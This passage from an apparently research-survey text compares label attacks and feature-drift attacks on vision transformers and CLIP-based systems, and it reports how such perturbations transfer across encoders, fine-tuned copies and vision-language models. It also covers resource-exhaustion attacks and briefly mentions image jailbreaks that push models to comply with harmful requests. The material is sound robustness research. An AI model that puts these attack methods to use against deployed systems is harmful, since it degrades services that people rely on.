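In practice, the two aims overlap more than this. The centred drift attacks in the ablation described earlier used no labels, yet they reduced the accuracy of linear heads on four self-supervised encoders to below 10%. Large drift therefore usually changes the predicted label. It is less clear how much drift a label attack causes.

### What label attacks leave in the features

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) investigated whether the internal features of a misclassified image still contain usable information about the clean one. They worked with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, before vision transformers existed. They first used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. Images reconstructed from the features of pictures attacked to change their label looked very similar to those reconstructed from the clean pictures,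 even though the network gave the attacked pictures the wrong label.

The usual measure, the share of labels that change, treats a switch from one breed of dog to another the same as a switch from a dog to a teapot. Ganeshan and colleagues also introduced two measures based on how a network ranks the classes by probability. The old label's new rank is the original class's position after the attack, and the new label's old rank is the winning class's position before it. Suppose a network ranks "tabby cat" first and "tiger cat" second for a clean image, then ranks "tiger cat" first and "tabby cat" third after an attack. The old label's new rank is 3 and the new label's old rank is 2, so the label has changed but the ranking has changed little. Ganeshan and colleagues average each rank over the images whose labels changed.

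For ResNet-152, with changes of at most 4 colour levels out of 255 and five PGD steps, they report these results:

| Aim of the attack | Labels changed | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Lift the best rival's score above the predicted class's | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Raise the probability of the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
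| Disrupt the features (their own attack) | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The attack on the gap between the original class and the highest-scoring other class changed almost every label, but the new top class had ranked fifth on average before the attack, and the original class still ranked around 22nd out of 1,000 afterwards. Aiming for the least likely class promoted classes that had ranked much lower, but left the original class fairly high in the ranking. Only the attack on the features changed both ranks substantially.

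Their own method, the Feature Disruptive Attack, needs no label. At each position in each layer, it computes the average activation of the clean image across the channels (the separate feature maps of a convolutional network). It then sorts the activations into those above the average and those below, on the assumption that the high ones mostly support the current prediction. For each layer, the attack increases

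log ‖low activations‖ − log ‖high activations‖

and it adds up these terms over the layers. It has the same purpose as a drift attack but doesn't minimise a cosine, so it avoids the flat starting point described in the previous section.

The difference between the two aims is clear in results on a network trained to resist attacks. With a bound of 8 levels, the attack on the gap to the best rival changed 87% of the labels, and both ranks averaged 11. The Feature Disruptive Attack changed only 80%, but its errors were much more severe, with average ranks of 119 and 82.

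The ranks measure drift only indirectly, because they stay the same when the features move without changing the scores. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between clean and perturbed features at the input to the final layer. They used 1,000 images, a bound of 8 levels and ten steps. On ResNet-152, the distance was between 0.37 and 0.60 for the three label attacks and 0.81 for their own attack. On Inception-V3, it was between 0.41 and 0.51 for the label attacks and 0.55 for theirs.

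The label attacks clearly moved the features, and on Inception-V3 they moved them almost as far as an attack designed to move them. None of these cosine distances can exceed 1, because the features at this layer of both networks cannot be negative, and even unrelated images have a positive cosine similarity.

The final-layer cosine also fails to predict the damage to other tasks. Ganeshan and colleagues gave the Inception-V3 perturbations to a caption generator built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. The generator's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to 48 under the attack that makes the predicted class less likely and to 5 under the Feature Disruptive Attack, although the cosine distances were similar, at 0.51 and 0.55. Part of the difference may come from how well each perturbation transfers to the fine-tuned copy, but perturbations with similar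 cosine distances can evidently remove very different amounts of information.

### Where label attacks move DINO embeddings

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) looked at where embeddings end up after a label attack. They used a self-supervised DINO ViT-S/16 with a linear head, which takes the class tokens of the last four layers, joined into a vector of 1,536 numbers. PGD with an l-infinity bound of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.8% to 0.0%.

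Rando and colleagues plotted these vectors with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The attacked images appeared near the clean images of their true class, although all of them were misclassified. They also formed separate groups within those clusters. The margin formula would lead us to expect this, since a small move in the right direction is enough to change a label.

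However, the map is weak evidence of how far the embeddings moved. UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, so a distance on the map doesn't correspond to a fixed distance between embeddings. Rando and colleagues also ran it with Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each number by the sum of the two absolute values. A change in a small number therefore counts as much as a proportional change in a large one, unlike in cosine or l2 distance. In addition, the plot that shows attacked images near their true class contains only ten random classes out of 1,000. If an attack makes the model classify a pelican as an albatross and the plot contains no albatrosses, the pelicans may still be the nearest cluster even after a large move.

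Their experiments with new heads are more informative. For these they grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and trained linear heads on the frozen encoder's output for clean or attacked images. The accuracies were:

| Head trained on | Tested on clean images | Tested on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97.53% | 0.00% |
| Attacked images | 0.61% | 99.86% |

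With nine classes, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so each head does far worse than chance on the kind of image it wasn't trained on. The attack must therefore have moved the embeddings systematically, though not necessarily very far. In the toy example, suppose the attack moves class A from (2, 1, 0) to (1.4, 1.6, 0) and class B from (1, 2, 0) to (1.6, 1.4, 0). A head trained on the attacked embeddings would learn the two classes the wrong way round, classifying every attacked image correctly and every clean image incorrectly. The cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings would still be 0.93 for both classes.

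A linear detector distinguished attacked from clean embeddings with 99.5% accuracy. This would be impossible in the toy example, where the attacked embeddings lie on the line between the two clean groups. In the real encoder, the attack must also have moved the embeddings of all classes in some common direction.

The 99.86% probably overstates how much information about the original class survives the attack. The head trained and tested on attacked images is more accurate than the one trained and tested on clean images. A perturbation can't make the picture itself clearer, so some of the information probably comes from the attack. PGD uses the true label in its loss and pushes each embedding in a direction that depends on that label, and a new head can learn to recognise that direction. A drift attack uses no label and would leave no such direct clue, so the same test on drift-attacked images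 would better show how much of the picture's own information survives.

### What a drift attack does to a classifier and a detector

A classifier always chooses one of its classes, even for a picture that belongs to none of them. Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector to reject such pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) uses a drift attack to make such a detector reject ordinary images. Its Away From Start attack is the basic drift attack on the cosine, without centring, within an l-infinity bound of 16/255. It takes 20 PGD steps with momentum, so each step also uses the gradients of earlier steps. Before about half of the steps, it randomly resizes the image. The resizing was meant to improve transfer, but it should also help the attack leave the clean image, because a resized copy's embedding differs slightly from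 the reference, which gives a nonzero gradient.

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked CLIP encoders used as zero-shot classifiers. Such a classifier embeds a text prompt for each class, such as "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name, and chooses the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding, so it needs no trained head. The detector, called Maximum Concept Matching, converts these similarities into probabilities with a softmax and rejects the image if the highest probability is below a threshold, which is set so that 95% of clean images pass.

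In the toy example, the clean embedding (2, 1, 0) has cosines of 0.89 with A and 0.45 with B, and a softmax gives A a probability of 0.61. At (2, 1, 5), the cosines fall to 0.37 and 0.18. The label is still A, but its probability drops to 0.55, so the detector would reject the image at a threshold of 0.58. At (1, 2, 0), the label changes to B with the same probability A had originally, 0.61, so the detector would accept the wrong label. The cosine with the clean embedding is 0.41 at (2, 1, 5) and 0.80 at (1, 2, 0).

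Away From Start affected both the classifier and the detector. For two of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, with full access to the attacked model, Inkawhich and colleagues report these percentages:

| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacked images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OxfordPets | 85.9 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Food101 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 ImageNet classes | 90.1 | 1.6 | 94.0 |
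| ViT-B/32 | 100 ImageNet classes | 83.0 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OxfordPets | 93.0 | 7.0 | 93.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Food101 | 91.3 | 0.2 | 87.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 ImageNet classes | 91.4 | 8.2 | 97.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 100 ImageNet classes | 87.1 | 3.3 | 62.7 |

The attack used no class information, yet it removed nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy. Random noise of the same maximum size had very little effect, so the direction of the perturbation caused the drop.

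Drift and misclassification don't always increase together. In all four tasks, the attack on ViT-L/14 left more labels correct than the attack on ViT-B/32, but the detector rejected more of the images. For ViT-B/32, the detector rejected 94% of the attacked images in the task with 20 ImageNet classes but only 51% in the one with 100. The attack never uses the list of classes, so the amount of drift is probably similar in both tasks, but with more prompts, a displaced embedding is more likely to land near one. The detector also performs worse with 100 classes on natural unfamiliar images. In the 100-class task, at least 48% of the attacked images passed the detector with a wrong label.

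Away From Start measures drift in the encoder's output, before CLIP's linear projection into the space that images share with text. In ViT-B/32, this projection reduces 768 numbers to 512, so at least 256 directions of movement have no effect on the cosines with the prompts. The attack could have wasted its budget on these directions, as in the first row of the toy table, but the accuracies show that it mostly didn't.

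Drift was visible on a map of a ViT-H/14 encoder's embeddings made with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP. With a bound of 4/255, the attacked images were still mixed in with the clean ones. At 8/255 they formed a single separate cluster, and Inkawhich and colleagues note that the classes within it may no longer be distinguishable. On the DINO map, the attacked images stayed near their true classes under a similar bound. The encoders and mapping methods also differ, so the choice of attack alone can't explain the contrast.

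Even this much drift doesn't always remove a picture's content from its embedding. Inkawhich and colleagues used a program that finds text to match a CLIP embedding. For a few attacked images, the text described something else, such as luggage instead of a train. In most of their examples it still roughly fitted the picture but was vaguer or mentioned odd textures. One hamburger was described as a sandwich, which would count as an error in a classification test.

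### Text prompts as class scores

Since CLIP compares images with text by cosine, a label attack on it can look almost the same as a drift attack. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked CLIP by solving

minimise cos(f(x + δ), t_y)

where t_y is the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the name of the class. The only difference from the drift objective is that t_y has replaced f(x). But this cosine is the score that a zero-shot classifier gives to class y, so the attack lowers the score of a particular class and needs to know which class that is. It is therefore a label attack. Takahashi and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful when the predicted class changes. They compared CLIP with DiffCLIP, a version that subtracts one attention map from another,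 and found that DiffCLIP's labels changed more often on photographs from the COCO collection. That result doesn't show which model's embeddings moved further.

An image's cosine with the prompt for its class can fall a good deal with very little drift. Suppose that cosine is 0.3, an angle of about 72.5 degrees. Lowering it to 0.2 makes the angle 78.5 degrees, so the embedding only has to turn by 6 degrees, which would leave its cosine with the clean embedding at 0.995. If the image's cosine with another class's prompt stayed at 0.25, the label would change.

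This objective doesn't guarantee a new label, though, because it doesn't include the other classes' scores, which may also fall. In the toy example, moving from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5) lowers the cosine with A from 0.89 to 0.37, but the cosine with B also falls and the label stays the same. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it depends on how the correct class's score compares with the others.

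Inkawhich and colleagues also used a prompt for the opposite purpose, to make the classifier accept images it should reject. They started from random noise and raised the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the prompt for a chosen class, which is a targeted label attack. They added a drift attack as a second term, with a quarter of the weight, that pushed the embedding away from that of the original noise. When they had access to the model, all 1,000 attacked noise images in each of two tasks got the chosen label and passed the detector. In their experience, the drift term wasn't essential but made the images transfer better to other models.

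### Harm without a wrong label

Some attacks aim to make a model use more time and electricity, rather than to cause drift or a wrong label. A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder, then writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end token, so longer answers use more of both. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to lengthen the answer by changing the image within an l-infinity bound of 8/255 and rewriting the user's prompt.

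The main term in the attack's image loss lowers the probability of the end token. A second term lowers the cosine similarity between the image's and the prompt's vectors inside the model, and a third regularises the model's internal vectors. None of these terms compares the perturbed image with the clean one, so the attack does not directly optimise for drift.

Ni and colleagues perturbed the image and rewrote the prompt. On COCO images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average answer grew from 80 words to 441, and the time per answer rose from 4.6 to 24 seconds. BLIP-2's average answer grew from 8 words to 373. The rewritten prompt accounts for part of this. With the original prompt, the image perturbation alone multiplied the estimated energy use by 11 for BLIP-2 and by between 2.4 and 4.3 for the other four models. Random noise within the same bound hardly changed answer length.

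These answers have no single correct label, and a long description of a picture can still be accurate. Ni and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.5, rate the answers against the original image and question. The average relevance rating fell from 4.49 for clean inputs to 3.59 under the full attack, a modest decline for answers several times as long.

The margin argument also applies to the end token. The model's last layer scores every possible next token, and an answer continues whenever the model picks something other than the end token. When the scores are close, a small change to the layer's input vector can change that choice, and a longer answer gives the model many more such choices. Energy use and answer length don't measure how far the image's embedding moved. Drift measured in a separate encoder such as CLIP would be even less direct evidence of that movement, because a perturbation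 computed for one model's encoder may have a much smaller effect on another's. A system that checks only for displaced embeddings or wrong labels could therefore miss this attack, whereas a limit on answer length would reduce the extra computation it causes, however far the embedding moved.

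## Effects on other tasks and other models

Pulfer and colleagues measured how badly drift attacks damage performance on different tasks, using 18 self-supervised vision transformers with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The attacks used the settings described earlier (50 steps, an l-infinity bound of 8/255 and a target of 40 dB). The encoders were trained with DINO, DINOv2, MAE, MSN, CAE, iBOT or I-JEPA. iBOT adds the prediction of hidden patches to DINO's method, and I-JEPA predicts the representations of some blocks of an image from another block. None of the 18 is a supervised ViT or DeiT.

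### Classification and segmentation

Pulfer and colleagues compare each drift attack with a task-specific attack, which uses the task's own head and tries to make its output wrong. For classification, this is a label attack. Their measure is relative efficiency:

η = 100 × (score under drift attack − clean score) / (score under task-specific attack − clean score)

A value of 0 means the drift attack did no harm, and 100 means it did as much harm as the task-specific attack.

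For the most detailed comparison, they froze two DINOv2 encoders and trained heads for classification and segmentation on PascalVOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it takes the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class and divides their number by the number of pixels that belong to the class in either the prediction or the true mask. It then averages over the classes. The results, in per cent, were:

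| Attack | ViT-S accuracy | ViT-S mIoU | ViT-B accuracy | ViT-B mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Drift, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Drift, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Drift, both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification attack | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation attack | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

On ViT-S, the drift attack on the patch tokens lowers mIoU by 69.8 points and the segmentation attack lowers it by 72.2, a relative efficiency of 97%. On ViT-B, the drift attack does slightly more damage than the segmentation attack, so the segmentation attack cannot have found the worst perturbation for its own task. Ordinary changes to the image do far less harm. Heavy JPEG compression, for example, leaves ViT-S with an accuracy of 95.8% and an mIoU of 81.2%.

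Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks do limited damage to other tasks. The main support for this is the segmentation attack, which leaves more than 40% of labels correct. But the classification attack severely damages segmentation, with a relative efficiency of 85% on ViT-S and 93% on ViT-B. On ViT-B it damages segmentation more than the drift attack on the class token does.

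Their example pictures seem to contradict these numbers. In four of the six examples, the classification attack left the outlines of the segmented objects nearly intact and changed only the class assigned to each object, and in another it hardly changed the mask. The mIoU measure explains much of the difference. If a model outlines a bus perfectly but labels it a train, the bus scores zero, just as it would if the outline had disappeared.

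The design of the head suggests how a whole object can change class at once. A linear head that reads the class token c together with each patch token p, as in their transfer experiments, gives each position the scores

W_c c + W_p p + b

If an attack moves c by d, it adds the same vector, W_c d, to the scores at every position. The predicted classes can then change across the picture while the patch tokens still separate the object from its background. A program that only needs outlines might therefore still work, even though the mIoU would be low.

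### Depth estimation

Classification accuracy cannot distinguish two attacks that both reduce it to zero, even if one is much stronger. Error in depth estimation, the task of predicting how far each pixel is from the camera, can keep growing. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested depth estimation on DINO and DINOv2 encoders, all of them ViTs, in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. Their drift attack starts from random noise and takes 20 steps to maximise the l2 distance between the clean and attacked images' embeddings, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

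On classification and segmentation, it nearly matched the task-specific attacks. The largest gap was on STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where DINOv2 ViT-B kept an accuracy of 20% under the drift attack and 0% under the label attack. The gap was much wider for depth. The table gives the root-mean-square error on NYU-Depth, a set of indoor scenes, and the relative efficiency that follows from it:

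| Encoder | Clean error | Drift attack | Depth attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 36% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |

Even these percentages may overstate how effective drift attacks are. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, maximised depth error directly on DINOv2 ViT-S, raising it from 0.55 to 6.41 with a bound of only 3/255. The heads may differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a depth attack can raise the error well beyond 2.60. Drift attacks can make depth estimates much worse without any knowledge of the task, but an attacker who knows the task can do several times more damage.

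### Image retrieval and zero-shot classification

Retrieval needs no trained head, because the system ranks stored pictures by how similar their embeddings are to that of a query picture. Pulfer and colleagues tested the attack on retrieval with DINOv2, using photographs of Oxford buildings. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the relevant pictures rank first. On easy queries, the attack reduced it from 82.1% to 0.6% for ViT-S, from 85.7% to 1.6% for ViT-B, from 87.9% to 1.0% for ViT-L and from 85.2% to 7.4% for ViT-G.

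The largest encoder was the most robust, but its retrieval score of 7.4% is still too low to be useful for search. Pulfer and colleagues attribute the greater success of their attacks on small models to those models' lower-dimensional embeddings. The retrieval results give this explanation little support, because ViT-L did slightly worse than ViT-B despite having more dimensions. Larger encoders also differ in depth and parameter count, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

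On a CLIP zero-shot classifier, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, from 55.95% to 0.03%. The correct class was among the top five guesses for only 0.21% of images, down from 83.39%. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%. The results are worse than chance because the attack moves the embedding away from its clean position, which was close to the prompt for the correct class, rather than just scrambling it.

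Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the patch tokens of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines whatever object a user points to or encloses in a box. They show damaged masks but give no score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Captions and questions

A vision-language model receives the encoder's vectors through a connector, a small network that converts them into vectors the language model can use. An attacker can ignore both the connector and the language model and just make the encoder's output drift. Pulfer and colleagues did this to PaliGemma, whose encoder is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions on COCO and accuracies on three kinds of question from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

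| Image quality | Captions (CIDEr) | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 45 dB | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 40 dB | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 35 dB | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

In one example, the attack changed the caption for a picture of three dogs beside a fire hydrant to a sentence about a cat eating a mouse on a table. The attacks harm question answering less than captioning. A guess is right about half the time on a yes/no question, and a language model can often guess the answer from the question's wording alone, whereas a caption depends almost entirely on the picture.

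*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same order on other models. It attacks CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, by lowering the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean patch tokens, with a perturbation bound of 4/255. Averaged over three models, the CIDEr score on COCO fell by 94.5%. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture, and by 45.2% on VQAv2. The abstract gives the 75.7% figure for question answering in general, but it is only the TextVQA result. *VEAttack* also found that the language model attends less to the image and more to the instruction when it answers questions than when it writes captions. This is consistent with the larger drop in captioning but does not prove the cause.

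Mei and colleagues also compared their drift attack with task-specific ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The strongest of these, an ensemble attack with access to the whole model, reduced the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero. The drift attack reduced them to 7.1 and 10.1%. It took about 8.5 hours on the caption data, compared with an estimated 42 for the ensemble, because it never has to run the language model. Perturbations that another task-specific method made for captioning did little harm to question answering, and vice versa. This is better evidence than the PascalVOC table that task-specific attacks are narrow, because it covers transfer in both directions.

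Mei and colleagues prove that drift has to reach the language model when the connector W is linear. If the encoder's vectors move by at least D, the connector's output moves by at least σD, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. The guarantee requires σ to be above zero and is weak when σ is small. With D = 10 and σ = 0.05, for example, the guaranteed movement is only 0.5. The proof also doesn't establish how the displaced vectors affect the language model's output, so the measured drops in performance are more informative.

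Belousov and colleagues found stronger perturbations by replacing PGD with the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). They repeated the PaliGemma experiment with both attacks at a bound of 3/255, or roughly 40 dB. At every step, SIA makes several copies of the image, applies random changes such as flips, rotations and noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. PGD left 82.4% of yes/no answers and 50.3% of number answers correct, while SIA left 71.0% and 32.4%. Researchers developed SIA to fool models they cannot access, but here it worked better than PGD even with full access to the encoder.

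Two related attacks target other internal quantities. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) misaligns CLIP's patch representations and reports strong effects on 20 models across four vision-language tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) attacks the attention mechanism together with the embedding and reports damage to several tasks.

### Transfer to other encoders

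In all of these results, the attacker has the same encoder that the target system uses. Pulfer and colleagues also tested perturbations from each of their 18 encoders on the other 17. At 40 dB, transfer was mostly weak and had no clear pattern. DINO and MSN were the easiest to affect with perturbations made on other encoders. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of model trained by the same method, but not consistently. Label attacks transferred no more reliably.

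A larger perturbation and a better optimiser changed this considerably. At 32 dB, which allows about 2.5 times the root-mean-square change of 40 dB, Pulfer and colleagues attacked an iBOT ViT-B and measured accuracy on three other Base encoders. The clean accuracies below come from their centring ablation on the same ten classes:

| Attack on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
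| Drift, PGD | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| Label, PGD | 63.3% | 44.3% | 83.1% |
| Drift, SIA | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |
| Label, SIA | 20.7% | 17.6% | 42.1% |

With PGD, the drift attack transfers less well than the label attack, although it disrupts iBOT itself more thoroughly. It transfers slightly better than the label attack with SIA. The choice of optimiser affects transfer far more than the choice between drift and a wrong label. The weak transfer at 40 dB was found with PGD at one budget, so it does not rule out stronger transfer by other methods.

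Mei and colleagues found that transfer also depends on how the attacked encoder was trained. They compared ordinary CLIP with FARE, a copy of CLIP fine-tuned to resist perturbations. The table gives COCO caption scores, with a bound of 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others:

| Attacked encoder | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
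| None | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations computed on CLIP barely affect FARE, mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL, even at 16/255, but those computed on FARE harm every model in the table. Mei and colleagues suggest that FARE is insensitive to small, superficial patterns, so an attacker has to find changes that also affect other encoders. This fits their token measurements, in which perturbations from FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while perturbations from CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

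### Why a rotated embedding cannot explain weak transfer

Gupta and colleagues explain failed transfer with the two networks described earlier, which give the same outputs but use different coordinates. An attacker can add a vector to the first network's representation in the direction that changes its output most. In the second network's representation, the same vector points in an arbitrary direction relative to the head.

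The fraction of the effect that survives a random rotation averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions. For the 768 dimensions of a ViT-B, that is about 3.6% of the original effect, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The calculated chance of keeping even 20% of the effect, in either direction, is below one in two million.

Drift attacks change only the image, and the following derivation, which is not in the paper, shows that the argument does not cover them. Let the second encoder be an exact rotation of the first, so that f₂(x) = R f₁(x) for every image x, including perturbed ones. A rotation leaves inner products unchanged:

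(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

It therefore also leaves lengths and cosines unchanged, which gives

cos(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x)) = cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(x))

for every perturbation δ. In two dimensions, for example, moving an embedding from (2, 1) to (1, 2) gives a cosine of 0.8. After a quarter turn, the same two embeddings are (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and their cosine is still 0.8.

Every δ thus causes the same drift in both encoders, so the gradient of the drift with respect to the pixels is also the same. PGD runs with the same starting point and settings would produce the same perturbed image on both, and the attack would transfer in full. Centring the embeddings doesn't change this, because the average embedding rotates along with the others.

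A more general change of coordinates can alter the amount of drift, as in the earlier rescaling example, but a head that compensates for the new coordinates still produces the same outputs.

Weak transfer between encoders must therefore come from real differences in how they respond to pixels. A rotation that matches two encoders' embeddings on clean photographs doesn't guarantee transfer, because it may fail on perturbed ones. For example, one encoder might be very sensitive to a faint diagonal pattern and another to a faint grid, neither of which occurs in ordinary photographs. Their embeddings could match perfectly on all clean images, but an attack on the first encoder would add the diagonal pattern, which would not affect the second.

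Comparing the most sensitive directions in pixel space for pairs of encoders would show how much of the failure to transfer comes from different sensitivities. Under an exact rotation, the encoders' Jacobians satisfy J₂ = RJ₁, so J₂ᵀJ₂ = J₁ᵀJ₁ and both encoders have the same most sensitive directions. Pulfer and colleagues report accuracies after transfer but not this comparison.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compares attention maps and finds that different encoders rely on different regions of the same image, so a perturbation concentrated in the regions important to one encoder may miss those important to another. The regions that matter to an encoder also differ from those LLaVA uses to generate an answer. Attention maps are only an indirect guide to sensitivity, though, because a region that receives little attention in the clean image can receive much more once an attacker changes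 it.

Gupta and colleagues also apply their argument to image jailbreaks, which are pictures altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. These often fail to transfer between models, and they suggest this is because the connector gives each model its own arrangement of image vectors. The arrangement matters for a jailbreak because it has to steer the language model towards a particular kind of answer, whereas a drift attack only has to change the vectors so that they no longer represent the picture. Mei and colleagues found that attacks computed on CLIP alone reduced the caption scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo to between 3.7 and 7.1, so different connectors offered little protection when the encoder was the same.

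### Fine-tuned copies

Pulfer and colleagues also tested transfer to adapted versions of an encoder. They fine-tuned DINOv2, MAE and MSN for ImageNet classification, either in full or with LoRA, and attacked the copies with perturbations computed on the originals. The accuracies on ten ImageNet classes were:

| Encoder | Attack | Original encoder | LoRA copy | Fully fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
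| DINOv2 | Drift | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | Label | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Drift | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Label | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Drift | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Label | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA offers almost no protection against these attacks. Pulfer and colleagues used it to add rank-8 matrices to the query and value projections in each block. In a ViT-B, this adds about 295,000 trainable parameters to 86 million frozen ones, so the fine-tuned copy can remain very similar to the original.

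Full fine-tuning restored accuracy under the drift attack to between 84.5% and 92.4%. The table does not give the fine-tuned copies' clean accuracy, so the remaining damage is unknown. The fine-tuned MAE reached 87.3% under attack, higher than the frozen encoder's 71.5% on clean images, so fine-tuning improved the classifier as well as weakening the attack. The label attacks transferred better to the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN, perhaps because the original and the copy had the same classification task. An attacker who didn't know the task would lack this advantage.

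Transfer to fine-tuned copies was much stronger in other experiments. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Their "backbone attack" is a drift attack on the cosine that uses only the public encoder. They report that it was more effective than black-box attacks that query the target many times, and often nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the target. But 19 of the 21 encoders are convolutional networks. The only transformers are a DeiT-Small trained with DINO and an XCiT-Small, which uses a different form of attention, so the overall result is weak evidence about ViTs.

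Some recent work on task-free attacks includes no transformers. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders from ten self-supervised methods, all of them ResNet18 networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. It also uses a matching attack, which is designed to reproduce the features of a chosen image.

The results in *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contrast most directly with those of Pulfer and colleagues. Zheng, Ma and colleagues attacked ViT-B encoders trained with MAE, DINO and the supervised method AugReg. The targets were copies of these encoders fine-tuned on ten other datasets, either in full or with one of two lighter methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens in the most vulnerable layers, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time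 on average. Here too, fully fine-tuned models were less vulnerable than those tuned with the lighter methods.

Zheng and colleagues also found that drift in the original encoder predicts the attack's success on the copy. The attack fooled more of the copies fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 as the tokens' cosine similarity fell, whichever layer it targeted. Someone without access to the copy could therefore choose between perturbations by measuring drift in the original encoder.

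Several differences could explain why full fine-tuning stopped one attack and not the other. Zheng and colleagues allow changes of 10/255 with no separate limit on image quality, which permits an l2 distance of up to about 15, compared with 3.9 at 40 dB. They also choose which layers to attack, while Pulfer and colleagues attack the final output. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, can change an encoder a great deal, whereas a shorter run on a smaller dataset may leave it close to the original even when every weight can be updated.

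Gupta and colleagues found something similar in language models. They fine-tuned copies of one Llama model on three datasets for up to 800 steps. The average cosine similarity between the copies' internal vectors stayed above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed models. Attacks on internal vectors consistently transferred between the copies but mostly failed between independent models. A direct test for vision transformers would be to fine-tune one encoder, save copies at intervals, run the same drift attack on each copy and report its clean accuracy.

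## Which tokens and layers are attacked

A ViT-B/16 computes 197 token vectors in each of its 12 blocks, and a drift attack can use any of them in its loss. Attacks usually target the class token, the patch tokens, both, or the average of the patch tokens, taken after the last block. They can also target the tokens of an earlier block, the queries, keys and values computed from them, or the attention weights.

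### Tokens and the heads that read them

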